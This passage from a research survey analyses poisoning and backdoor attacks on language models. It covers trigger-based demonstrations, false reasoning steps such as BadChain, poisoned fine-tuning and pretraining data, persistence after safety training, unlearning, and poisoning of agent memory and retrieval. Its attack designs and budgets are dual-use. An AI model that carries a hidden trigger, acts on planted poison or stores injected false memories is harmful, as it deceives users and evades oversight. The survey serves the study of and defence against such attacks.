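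XGBoost might well have learned the trigger from the poisoned rows. A decision tree could separate them from nearly all other rows with a single split on whether a triggered feature is above 5. Nassiri and colleagues cite a study in which Pleiter and colleagues trained XGBoost on tables containing triggers and found strong backdoors. Comparing poisoning through context with poisoning through training would require fitting XGBoost to the same ten poisoned rows.

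### Triggers in reasoning steps

On harder tasks, adding a trigger and changing the answer may not be enough. *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) studies chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt's demonstrations show worked reasoning before the answer. The attack adds the trigger to some of the example questions, inserts an extra step near the end of their reasoning and changes their answers to match. In arithmetic problems, for example, the extra step multiplies the result by 2.1. If the attack works, the model solves a new question containing the trigger normally, then multiplies its answer by 2.1.

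They tested four models on six tasks in arithmetic, common-sense reasoning and manipulating letters. The attack's average success rate was 97.0% on GPT-4, 87.1% on PaLM 2, 85.1% on GPT-3.5 and 76.6% on Llama 2. When they kept the trigger and the wrong answer but left out the extra step, success never exceeded 18.3%. The step seems to give the model a rule it can apply to new problems, whereas a wrong number at the end of correct reasoning looks like a mistake. When asked to interpret the trigger phrase, GPT-4 usually described it as calling for an additional operation.

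These averages overstate the attacker's control because they include responses that contain the extra step but don't end in the answer the attacker wanted. On a set of competition mathematics problems, one version of the attack succeeded on 89.1% of questions for Llama 2, but only 6.7% of its answers were the ones the attacker wanted. Llama 2 solved only a third of these problems without an attack, so it usually multiplied a result that was already wrong. GPT-4, which is better at mathematics, gave the exact answer the attacker wanted about 47% of the time on these problems and about 90% of the time on primary-school problems. A capable model is more useful to this attacker because it carries out the false step as reliably as the correct ones.

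Taking a majority vote over ten attempts, which usually improves accuracy, did not help. The attack did at least as well with voting as without it in 41 of 48 comparisons. Voting removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but the model tended to repeat the same false step.

Testing accuracy on clean questions would sometimes have exposed BadChain. GPT-4's accuracy barely changed on most tasks, but GPT-3.5's fell from 59.6% to 42.6% on the competition problems with one trigger, and Llama 2's fell from 49.6% to 30.5% on the primary-school problems with another. The backdoor is also visible in the demonstrations and in the model's written reasoning, where a user could notice an unexplained multiplication. Users couldn't check the reasoning if a service showed only the final answer.

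In Thought-Transfer, Chaudhari and colleagues put false reasoning into training data. They altered 10 of 1,000 reasoning traces and fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the full set. They either appended a second piece of reasoning about the attacker's subject to the original trace or had a language model blend the two. In one test, the altered traces came from organic chemistry problems and promoted a textbook that doesn't exist. The trained model recommended this book in 79% of its answers about chemistry learning materials and in none of its answers on other topics.

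The attack also worked across subjects. Altered chemistry traces led the model to recommend a particular VPN service in 69% of its answers about online privacy. Implanting false claims was harder. The model repeated one about chemistry 43% of the time and one about the anonymity of VPNs 22% of the time. No training question was about the target subjects, which the paper calls unseen, but the altered traces did discuss them, so the training data linked the VPN to privacy.

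The poisoned model also did better than the original Qwen model on standard tests, as the attacker intended (section 2). On one set of mathematics problems, it scored 88.2%, compared with 78.0% for the original. The 990 clean samples probably caused the improvement, since scores stayed about the same when the researchers varied the share of poisoned samples.

In this attack, the topic of the question acts as the trigger, so nobody has to insert one. Thought-Transfer is therefore a backdoor only in a broad sense, and a tester can discover it without knowing any secret phrase. The false recommendation will appear when the tester asks about chemistry textbooks, but not in a test that uses only mathematics and science problems.

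The attacks make very different demands on the attacker when the query arrives:

| Attack | Where the association is stored | What must happen when the query arrives |
|---|---|---|
| ICLAttack, trigger sentence | Correctly labelled demonstrations | The sentence must be in the query, preferably at the end |
| ICLAttack, altered template | Demonstrations in unusual wording | The service must use the same wording around the query |
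| Backdoor of Nassiri and colleagues | Mislabelled rows in the context | The query row must contain the extreme values |
| BadChain | Demonstrations with a false reasoning step | The trigger must be in the user's question |
| Thought-Transfer | Weights trained on altered reasoning | Someone must ask about the chosen topic |

BadChain has the most demanding requirements, because the person asking the question is the victim and has no reason to write a rare trigger phrase. Xiang and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker can change the user's prompt, either by selling a prompt-writing service or by intercepting messages on their way to the model. An interceptor could also tamper with the model's reply, so the prompt seller is again the more interesting case. But if the seller's prompt adds the trigger to every question, it will corrupt every answer and anyone who tests it will notice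 immediately, so the seller needs a way to add the trigger only to certain questions.

With Thought-Transfer, the attacker has nothing more to do after uploading the dataset, but cannot choose when the behaviour appears. Someone with a secret trigger can leave a backdoor unused for months and then use it once, whereas the false textbook recommendation appears whenever anyone asks for one.

### A backdoor in weights that meets the user's examples

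So far, the attacker has controlled either the weights or the examples in the context. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) combines the two settings. The attacker publishes a language model with a backdoor in its weights, and users then write their own prompts for it. The attacker chooses a task, such as judging sentiment, and wants the trigger to force one answer however a user sets up the task. The model must also still perform well on clean inputs for that task and on any other tasks people might use it for.

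This is harder than planting a backdoor in an ordinary classifier, which receives only the text to classify. Here the demonstrations, their format and even the names of the labels are unknown to the attacker. The researchers fine-tuned three models on a mixture of clean and triggered examples, all in a single format. They minimised

classification loss on the mixture + λ × ‖θ̂ − θ‖,

where θ stands for the original weights, θ̂ for the new ones and λ for the penalty on moving away from the original. Without this penalty, the backdoor often failed in formats it hadn't been trained on.

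The backdoored models then received four clean demonstrations in formats and with label names that differed from the training examples. On film reviews, the trigger produced the attacker's answer in 100% of cases for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, 99% for GPT-Neo-2.7B and 48% for GPT-Neo-1.3B. The smallest model had given that answer 31% of the time before the backdoor was added, so the attack added only 17 percentage points. On a task with 14 classes, the attack succeeded 81% of the time on GPT-J but only 2% on the smallest model. In a further test, GPT-J's backdoor worked more than 90% of the time in each of 12 new formats for film reviews.

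The ICLAttack paper compares these figures with its own and reports 96.8% on GPT-Neo-1.3B, about twice the 48% achieved by poisoning the weights. The comparison is unfair because the ICLAttack attacker writes the demonstrations, while an attacker who poisons the weights has to work with whatever the user writes.

A user who tries to improve the prompt can make the backdoor more effective. Across the formats, higher accuracy on clean reviews came with higher attack success, and the most accurate prompt for each model was also among those with the highest attack success. One likely reason is that the model learned the backdoor as part of the sentiment task, so a prompt that makes the task clearer would also strengthen the trigger's effect. Clean demonstrations contain no trigger, so they give the model no evidence against the association.

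Demonstrations can weaken a backdoor by showing that its trigger has nothing to do with the answer. Kandpal and colleagues added the trigger to the user's demonstrations and kept their labels correct. Attack success fell, and it fell further as more demonstrations contained the trigger. But a user can write such demonstrations only if they know the trigger, and in that case they would probably stop using the model. ICLAttack does the reverse, using correctly labelled examples to create an association between the trigger and an answer.

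The effect was weaker in larger models, which the paper interprets as a sign that they rely more on their training and less on the prompt. That seems to conflict with Wei and colleagues' finding that larger models are better at following flipped labels (section 4). But the larger models may instead have learned the backdoor more firmly. In the Bayesian terms of section 3, suppose that both large and small models give the context the same weight, so that each correct demonstration with a trigger divides the odds that the trigger determines the answer by five. After four such demonstrations, the probability would be about 62% for a large model that started with odds of 999 to 1, and about 1% for a small model that started at 9 to 1. These numbers are hypothetical, and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

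Planting the film-review backdoor in GPT-J also lowered its score for translating German into English from about 28.5 to 11.8 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. Someone who tried the model on translation would probably notice. Poisoned demonstrations don't change the weights, so they don't harm the model's performance on other tasks in this way. Users with access to the weights could also remove the backdoor from GPT-Neo-2.7B by training it on ordinary text for as few as 500 steps, although the result depended on the text.

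Whether a backdoor in the weights works therefore depends partly on a context the attacker doesn't control. A backdoor planted in the prompt likewise depends partly on how the model was trained, which is outside that attacker's control. *Critical-CoT* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model to check demonstrations for malicious reasoning steps, so that it would ignore such a backdoor.

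## How many poisoned examples an attack needs

A poison budget can be measured by the number of poisoned examples, their share of the data, or the resources the attacker needs to place them. An attack can be small by one measure and large by another. For example, one poisoned demonstration in a prompt of five is a fifth of the demonstrations. Ten triggered rows, 0.5% of a 2,000-row context, misled tabular foundation models (section 5). Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor in a language model with 13 billion parameters using 250 documents, or 0.00016% of its training text.

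The number and share of poisoned items also depend on whether we count examples, tokens or uses in training. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for poisoned fine-tuning data, added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones. These made up about 1% of the examples but, in a typical setting, 1.8% of the tokens, because they were longer than average. Training also went through the data six times, so it used each poisoned example six times.

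These experiments put the poison straight into the data, so they don't measure how hard it is for an attacker to get it there. An employee with write access can add a table row in seconds, but an outsider may not be able to add one at all. Someone who publishes a whole dataset can poison ten examples or a thousand in a single upload.

| Poison | Number | Share | What the attacker must arrange |
|---|---|---|---|
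| A demonstration in a prompt of five | 1 | 20% | Write access to the pool, and selection for the prompt |
| Triggered rows in a table of network traffic | 10 | 0.5% of rows | Write access to the labelled table |
| Fine-tuning examples in *PoisonForge* | 10 | 1% of examples | A developer who trains on the dataset |
| Documents in the corpus of a 13-billion-parameter model | 250 | 0.00016% of tokens | Pages that a data collector copies and filters keep |

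The number of examples an attacker must poison in a demonstration pool depends on how the program selects them. Suppose it draws five at random, and one poisoned demonstration is enough to mislead the model. To get at least one into half of all prompts, the attacker has to poison about 13% of the pool, which is 130 examples in a pool of 1,000 and 1,300 in a pool of 10,000. If the program instead retrieves the examples nearest to the query, the attacker needs only one close copy of a known query (section 2).

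### 250 documents in corpora of different sizes

If a backdoor required a fixed share of the training data, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. In earlier work, Yiming Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the pretraining data. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, that share is about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used.

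Souly and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs that many by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for balancing model size and data, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and repeated every combination with three random seeds, which made 72 models.

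The backdoor makes a model produce gibberish when it reads a trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and they counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, where the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

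Of the three numbers tested, 250 was the smallest that worked, so the true minimum could lie anywhere between 100 and 250, and it could vary with model size within that range. The timing of the backdoor's appearance during training is better evidence for a constant number. Halfway through training, models of all sizes had trained on half of the poisoned documents but on very different amounts of clean text. The backdoor still appeared at similar stages across model sizes, especially in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

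More clean text might dilute the poison, while larger models learn from fewer examples. Model size and data grew together in most of these runs, so the two effects could have cancelled out. The runs with half and twice the usual amount of text separate them, though only over a fourfold range of data.

The researchers also tested a different behaviour, in which the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They continued the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had already trained on.

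However, the attack needed more poisoned examples when each training batch contained more of them. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poison. When they filled whole batches with it, the attack became strong after four batches, whether the model had previously trained on 35,000 clean batches or 142,000. At 1,024 examples per batch, four batches contain about 4,000 poisoned examples, so the figure of 250 doesn't apply to every attack.

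Their fine-tuning experiments kept the model fixed and increased the data a hundredfold. In one, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. They fitted the attack success rate with

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k),

where n is the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. The number barely changes, while the share falls from 3% to 0.03%. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so this one is a summary of the range they tested and not a law.

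The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's public service, to answer in German when a question contained the trigger. The attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate affected the number needed more than the amount of clean data did. With 1,000 examples, the number rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers reduced the learning rate to a sixteenth of its earlier value.

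Producing gibberish, switching language and dropping a refusal are simple behaviours. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated ones need more poison. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that cause hidden tool calls in AI agents, suggests that some do. Its 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B combined 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples with 795 to 3,181 benign ones. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a success rate of 90%, even though 750 poisoned examples make up 49% of a dataset with 795 benign ones. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, and near that threshold the outcome depended on the random seed.

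The share of poisoned examples also matters in these runs. The benign examples keep the backdoor conditional on its trigger. If the poisoned examples outnumber them, the model misbehaves even without the trigger, and the backdoor is no longer hidden. The attacker in *SilentCall* therefore needs a minimum number of poisoned examples but must also keep their share of the data below a maximum.

### Two theories from September 2026

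An explanation for the constant number would have to show why clean text doesn't dilute the poison. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a partial one. They analyse a single artificial neuron that separates two classes of points. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those points by a distance α in the direction of the trigger and gives them the other class's label. For small π, success depends on

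- π × α², if the neuron can only draw a straight boundary;
- π × α⁴, if it can also learn a feature that detects the trigger.

A model that learns features is therefore easier to attack. On images of handwritten digits, with 1% of the examples poisoned and equally strong triggers, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% of the time without it.

Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism consistent with the results of Souly and colleagues. If clean data grow twentyfold while the number of poisoned examples stays the same, the fraction π falls to a twentieth, and the attacker has to make the trigger about 2.1 times as strong to keep π × α⁴ constant. Without feature learning, it would have to be 4.5 times as strong. In the pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues, however, the trigger stayed the same. The theory thus explains why dilution hinders the attacker less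 than one might expect, but under it, a trigger of fixed strength still needs poisoned examples to make up a constant share of the data.

In the formulas of Seddik and Seddik, a trigger's strength is relative to how much clean data vary in the same direction. Their proof assumes that clean data vary at least a little in every direction, and so provide some evidence about the trigger. But clean text has no such variation for a phrase that never occurs in it. As the variation shrinks towards zero, so does the trigger strength that the formulas require, and a very small share of poisoned examples could be enough. This could bring the theory closer to the experiments, but Seddik and Seddik do not make this argument, and their proof does not cover zero variation.

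Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, study general damage instead of backdoors. They trained language models on corpora with different poison rates ε, and measured Δ, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. The results roughly followed

Δ ≈ C × ε^a,

where the exponent a was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. This is surprising because in a smooth model at its optimum, a small error in the weights of size ε should raise the loss by about ε², which would make a equal to 2.

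To explain smaller exponents, they solve a regression problem with P unknown weights and D examples, in which each example gives evidence about only one weight. On average, a weight has (1 − ε) × D/P clean examples and ε × D/P poisoned ones. Some clean examples have extreme values, which carry useful information, and the learner has to clip extremes because poison can hide among them. A number q describes how rare the extremes are, with a larger q meaning rarer. The exponent then depends on how much data there is per weight:

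| | Few examples per weight (D/P stays fixed) | Many examples per weight (D/P grows without limit) |
|---|---|---|
| What one poisoned example does | Changes its weight a lot, because few clean examples oppose it | Changes its weight very little |
| What the poison rate determines | How many weights the poison reaches | How far the poison moves every weight |
| Exponent a | q/(q + 2) | 2 − 2/q |
| Effect on damage of cutting ε to a hundredth, for q = 2 | Falls to a tenth | Falls to a hundredth |

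In both regimes the average damage depends on the poison rate, so neither implies that an attack needs a constant number of poisoned examples. Halder and colleagues do not calculate the success of a backdoor, but their model suggests how many poisoned examples an attacker would need to move one chosen weight by a given amount if all the poison targeted that weight. The number would be proportional to the number of clean examples that affect the weight, which is about D/P, the ratio of data to weights. If the number of weights grows in proportion to the data, the attacker needs the same number of poisoned examples. If only the data grow, the attacker needs a constant share of the data.

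This inference fits the main pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues, where parameters and data grew together, but not their fine-tuning runs, where the model stayed the same and the number of poisoned examples needed hardly rose with a hundred times more data. It would fit the fine-tuning runs if clean examples gave no evidence about the attacked weight, because the attacker would then need the same number of poisoned examples however much clean data there was. It is plausible that clean examples give no evidence about a weight that responds only to a rare trigger.

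### False facts and poisoned writing tasks

A false fact differs from a trigger because clean text often contains the true version. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using only texts about 52 facts. Each text gave either the right answer, such as Paris for the capital of France, or a plausible wrong one, such as Marseille. The texts imitated news reports, forum posts, encyclopedia entries and other styles, so each claim appeared in many forms.

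With 10% false texts, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9% of the time. With 50%, they gave it only 27 to 33% of the time, presumably because the original pretraining had already taught them the true answer. With 90% or more, they gave it over 55% of the time, and the largest model reached the highest rate, about 64%. (The paper's abstract gives the figure of over 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100%, which the result at 50% contradicts.) Unclear answers stayed at roughly 25 to 35%, so the false texts mostly replaced right answers with wrong ones and did not make the models less certain.

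The length of training was the same in every run, so the number of false texts rose together with their share. These results alone cannot show which of the two mattered. A rough calculation suggests that the share did. The full dataset has 147,884 texts about 212 subjects, or about 700 each. If the 52 facts were typical, the runs with 10% poison contained about 70 false texts and 630 true ones per fact. Seventy is within the range that was enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch language after a trigger, but here it had little effect on the answers. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models and training methods were different.

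Sun and colleagues tested small numbers of poisoned examples in attacks without a rare trigger phrase. Their attacker wants the model to include certain content, such as the year 1997 or any country in Central America, whenever it does a particular task, such as writing a poem from a title. The 1,000 clean examples came from 20 other tasks, so the training data contained no clean poems to counteract the ten poisoned ones.

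Across 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, the attack success rate on poems averaged 38.8%. It depended much more on the poison's design than on the model's size. With the design that worked best for each model, the rate exceeded 70% on 11 of the 12 and reached 91.5% on Qwen-3-8B. The chosen content appeared in less than 0.5% of outputs on other tasks. Ten examples were sometimes enough to teach a general rule. In one design, the examples contained only seven different years, but the trained models used an average of 39, most of which were not in the poison.

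The number and share of poisoned examples only roughly predict how often this attack succeeds, because success also depends on how often each poisoned text mentions the target and how long the text is. When the attacker wanted one fixed word or name, mentioning it five times in each poisoned text instead of once raised the average success rate from 26.0% to 57.7%. With a single mention, the success rate was 33.7% when the poems were about 100 words long and 11.4% when they were about 1,000.

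Training settings mattered even more. The average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, but only 4.7% with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. Sun and colleagues think full fine-tuning spreads the poison's influence more thinly across the weights. But they also used a learning rate ten times lower for full fine-tuning, and Souly and colleagues found that attacks need more poisoned examples at lower learning rates. So the gap may have little to do with LoRA itself.

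*PoisonForge* does not settle whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters, because the researchers never varied the amount of clean data. In a small test on a story-writing task, they doubled the number of poisoned examples to 20, which also almost exactly doubled the share, and the success rate of one design rose from 4.8% to 28.6%.

### Whether clean data compete with the poison

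These results may fit together if the amount of clean data matters only when it contains evidence about the inputs the attacker cares about. Let k be the number of poisoned examples an attack needs, and m the number of clean examples that show the normal answer for the same inputs. A simple version of the idea is

k = k₀ + b × m,

where k₀ is the number needed without competition, and b is how many poisoned examples it takes to cancel one competing clean example. If the dataset grows but m doesn't, the attacker needs a constant number. If m grows in proportion to the dataset, the attacker needs roughly a constant share. In the Bayesian example of section 3, k₀ was three and b was one. The rule is an inference from several studies, none of which tested it directly.

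A clean example apparently has to contain the trigger to compete with the poison. In the German experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the clean examples were questions of the same kind as the poisoned ones, with English answers, but none contained the rare trigger. Making the dataset a hundred times larger hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. Kandpal and colleagues' results (section 5) also suggest that the trigger matters, since correctly labelled demonstrations containing it weakened a backdoor in the weights.

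In the Llama experiment of Souly and colleagues, the dataset included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal, for every poisoned example. Only the harmless, unrelated data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if refusals greatly outnumbered the poisoned examples, as they might in a company's real safety data. The rule implies that the extra refusals would make little difference as long as none of them contained the trigger.

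*Layer of Truth* is consistent with the rule, but the rule does not easily explain why common facts shifted more than specialised ones. The models had presumably read the truth about common facts more often during pretraining, so those facts should have been harder to overturn. Repetition in earlier training may matter less than competing examples in the current training data, or the false answers to the specialised questions may have been less believable.

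In *PoisonForge*, ten poisoned examples achieved very little under full fine-tuning even though there were no clean poems to counteract them, so a lack of competition is not enough for an attack to succeed. In the formula, k₀ depends on the behaviour, the training settings, the wording of the poison and how it is spread over the batches. Ten examples were enough for most models in the best designs of *PoisonForge*, while the attack on Pythia that filled whole training batches with poison took about 4,000.

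Genuine duplicates of the attacked row give the clearest evidence that relevant clean rows protect a prediction against poison in the context. Alparslan found that one mislabelled copy of a table row never prevailed over a genuine copy with the true label, and even five prevailed over only a few. For rows without duplicates, three mislabelled copies were enough to mislead both of the tabular foundation models he tested almost every time. His contexts contained up to 2,400 rows, so one or two relevant rows protected a prediction more than hundreds of others did. He concludes that the position of a row matters, not the number of rows.

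In regression, by contrast, all the clean examples in a prompt provide evidence about the same hidden weights, so they all counteract the poison, and robustness depended on the proportion of poisoned examples (section 3). The ten-row backdoor in network traffic, however, resembles a rare trigger, because few if any clean rows had such extreme values.

In a context, unlike in training data, even irrelevant examples can take some attention weight away from the poison, which limits the rule. By the formula in section 3, a match score 8 points above all others guarantees a forged example 88% of the weight among 400 positions, but only 7% among 40,000. A constant number of poisoned rows may therefore work across ordinary tables but fail in a very long context, unless the model has learned to give irrelevant rows almost no weight.

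Researchers could easily test the rule on tables, where they don't need to retrain the model. They could keep the ten triggered rows and add 18,000 rows of ordinary traffic to the 2,000-row context. If the rule is right, the backdoor should stay almost as strong. They could then return to the original 2,000 rows and replace a few dozen ordinary ones with rows that contain the trigger but have the correct label. This should weaken the backdoor far more than adding the 18,000 ordinary rows did.

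## How long the effect lasts and how far it spreads

A poisoned system may misbehave for an hour or for years, towards one person or every user, and on one task or many. These measures don't always rise together. For example, the false textbook recommendation in section 5 lasts as long as people use the poisoned model, and any user may see it, but it appears only in answers about chemistry learning materials.

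A model keeps its weights but not its context (section 1). Context poisoning can still last if the poison is in a database that supplies one request after another, and later training can weaken or remove poison in the weights.

### Poison in the weights after safety training

Before releasing a pretrained language model, developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on good answers to requests. Many then use direct preference optimisation, which trains it to favour the better of two answers. If the data used in these later stages is clean, it might remove the effects of poisoned pretraining data.

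To find out, Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens (*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, 2024). Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens and imitated chats between a user and an assistant. Because an outside attacker wouldn't know the developer's chat format, the researchers wrote the poison in the formats of five other models. They then applied both kinds of later training, using helpfulness and safety data, and compared each poisoned model with a clean one.

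| Attack | Trigger | Result after later training, with 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Yes | Gibberish in reply to as many as 100% of prompts with the trigger |
| Context extraction | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more of their prompts than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Belief manipulation | No | Models favoured the attacker's product or false claim more often than clean models did |
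| Jailbreaking | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |

Denial of service also survived at a poison rate of 0.001%, about a million tokens, but did not clearly survive at 0.0001%. Belief manipulation may matter more in practice because it needs no trigger and can affect anyone who asks about the subject.

In this study, an attack "persists" if the final model differs measurably from a clean one. That is a low bar, since an attack could lose most of its original effect and still meet it. The researchers don't report how much of the effect the later training removed, because they found most of the attacks hard to measure before that training.

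*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measures how much of the effect remains after instruction tuning when an attacker plants poison in public online discussions to favour one of two entities. With 0.1% poison, a model with 65 million parameters chose the favoured entity 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Instruction tuning reduced the gap to 7.4 points, about 40% of the original effect. In models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15% remained. The smallest model kept nearly 60% of the effect at lower poison rates, but those gaps were only a few points before tuning.

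The failed jailbreak seems to conflict with earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues. As *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) recounts, they fine-tuned backdoors into models in 2024 and found that the backdoors survived clean safety training. They added these backdoors after pretraining, using large amounts of malicious data, which may have made the backdoors harder to remove. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that their own models were too weak to learn the jailbreak properly. When the trigger was present, these models often produced incoherent text instead of a harmful answer.

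The result may also contradict the rule proposed in section 6, that clean examples compete with a backdoor only if they contain its trigger. The safety data contained no trigger, so under that rule it should have left the jailbreak intact. The jailbreak's disappearance is evidence against the rule, but only if the models had learned the jailbreak before safety training.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their 250-document backdoor would survive realistic safety training, and they note that continued clean training may eventually remove some backdoors. So although 250 documents are enough to poison a freshly pretrained model, the backdoor might not survive in the chatbot built from it.

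### What it costs to remove a planted behaviour

The most thorough remedy is to delete the poisoned documents from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. This requires knowing which documents are poisoned, since a model retrained on the same data would learn the same behaviour. Retraining is also expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to make an existing model unlearn a backdoor.

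Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, 2026) studied six models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with up to eight backdoors in each. A trigger of three unrelated words made the model switch language, change sentiment, change letter case or write a fixed sentence. To remove one backdoor, they trained the model on ordinary web text for 20 more steps. They inserted the trigger into 1% of the samples and left the text that followed it unchanged, so the model learned to ignore the trigger.

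Twenty steps of unlearning used about 84 million tokens, including roughly 205 samples that contained the trigger. Retraining one of Zhang and colleagues' models from scratch would take about 1,200 times as much text, so unlearning requires comparatively little training if the developer knows the trigger.

A developer who doesn't know the trigger could try to remove the backdoor with further clean training. In this experiment, 20 steps of training on text without any trigger did not change the attack success rates. Kandpal and colleagues did remove a backdoor by training on ordinary text (section 5), but they trained for 500 steps and had planted the backdoor by fine-tuning.

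Unlearning one backdoor sometimes removed others. When Bouger and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to ignore the trigger for German, the trigger for French also stopped working. But the backdoors that produced a fixed sentence remained almost fully active unless the training targeted them. The researchers suggest that a developer could plant a known backdoor and then remove it, in the hope of removing an attacker's backdoor too.

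*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 115 experiments on this kind of procedure. Planting the known backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and unlearning it removed almost all the rest. When a model contained up to four backdoors planted together, planting the known one erased only about 36%. Removing one known backdoor from such a group still removed 52 of the 60 others. The researchers could count the eight that remained because they knew every trigger, but a developer who didn't know the attacker's trigger could not tell whether that backdoor remained.

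### How a context passes poison to later requests

How long context poisoning lasts and how many people it reaches depend on the program that builds each new context.

Suppose a service handles 10,000 requests a day and one of its demonstrations is poisoned. If the developer puts that demonstration in a shared prompt template, all 10,000 requests contain it. If a program instead draws five demonstrations at random from a pool of 1,000 for each request, about 50 requests a day contain it. The poison lasts equally long in both cases, but it reaches 200 times as many requests through the template.

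A retrieval system limits the effect to people who ask about related subjects. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model receives harmful documents along with safe ones. Their collection had equal numbers of harmful and safe documents on the same topics, covering risky financial advice and extreme sports. A program retrieved eight documents for each question, and harmful ones made up 26% of the retrieved documents on finance and 46% of those on sports.

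The researchers gave the same eight documents to the model, mainly Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, in two ways. In one prompt, the documents served as evidence for the model to consult. The other asked the model to continue the pattern of responses in them. On questions about the documents' topics, the model gave these shares of unsafe answers:

| Topic | Documents as evidence | Documents as a pattern to continue |
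|---|---|---|
| Finance | 1.0% | 18.8% |
| Sports | 2.6% | 54.5% |

The way a developer presents retrieved text can therefore matter more than whether some of it is harmful. However, the harmful documents in this study contained reckless advice, which a model can recognise as such. A false opening time for a museum doesn't look wrong, so the low rates in the middle column don't show that false facts are equally harmless. In addition, half of the collection was harmful, far more than most attackers could arrange. Attacks such as PoisonedRAG (section 2) are designed to get a few poisoned passages retrieved from a mostly clean collection.

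The documents in a retrieval collection stay the same until someone edits them, but an agent's memory changes as the agent works. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, describes the process with two equations:

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t) and M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t).

Before session t, the retrieval step ρ selects material c_t from the memory M_{t−1} for the task x_t. After the session, the writing step U uses the session's record, τ_t, to update the memory to M_t. If the agent reads a false statement in session 5, the statement becomes part of τ₅ and may enter M₅. If it does, the agent can retrieve it in session 6, when the page that contained it is no longer in the context.

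The agent may also write a report in session 6 that relies on the false statement. If the writing step stores a summary of that report, the memory contains the false statement twice, in different words. Deleting the original entry would not remove the summary. *MemoryDojo* refers to "cumulative effects" of this sort, and they make the memory harder to clean than a collection of documents.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports attacks on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in which outside content caused the assistant to save a fabricated memory about its user. The assistant could use that memory in later sessions, after the malicious content was gone. The effect can therefore last as long as the memory does, although it may reach only one person if each user has a separate memory.

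Researchers disagree about how much access such an attack requires. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* lists an agent's long-term memory among the parts of a system that ordinary web users can't reach. These users can't edit the memory directly, but they can reach it through the attack in *Hidden in Memory*.

This indirect route may still be hard to exploit. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that an earlier attack, Zombie Agents, works only if the memory stores the same malicious text hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent. But *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) concludes that frequent memory writes and retrievals, which help an agent with long tasks, also give an attacker more opportunities. Storing less to limit poisoning may therefore make an agent less useful.

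False information has already misled deployed agents, as in the recent incidents with Meta's customer support agents that *When Agents Remember Too Much* cites. But an agent can make such a mistake within a single conversation, so we can't infer from these incidents how often poisoned information stays in memory.

### Deletion and the evidence it leaves

Deleting poison from a live context restores the model's behaviour at once. This helps the defender, but Alparslan notes that an attacker can also remove the trace of the attack by deleting the poisoned row after a prediction.

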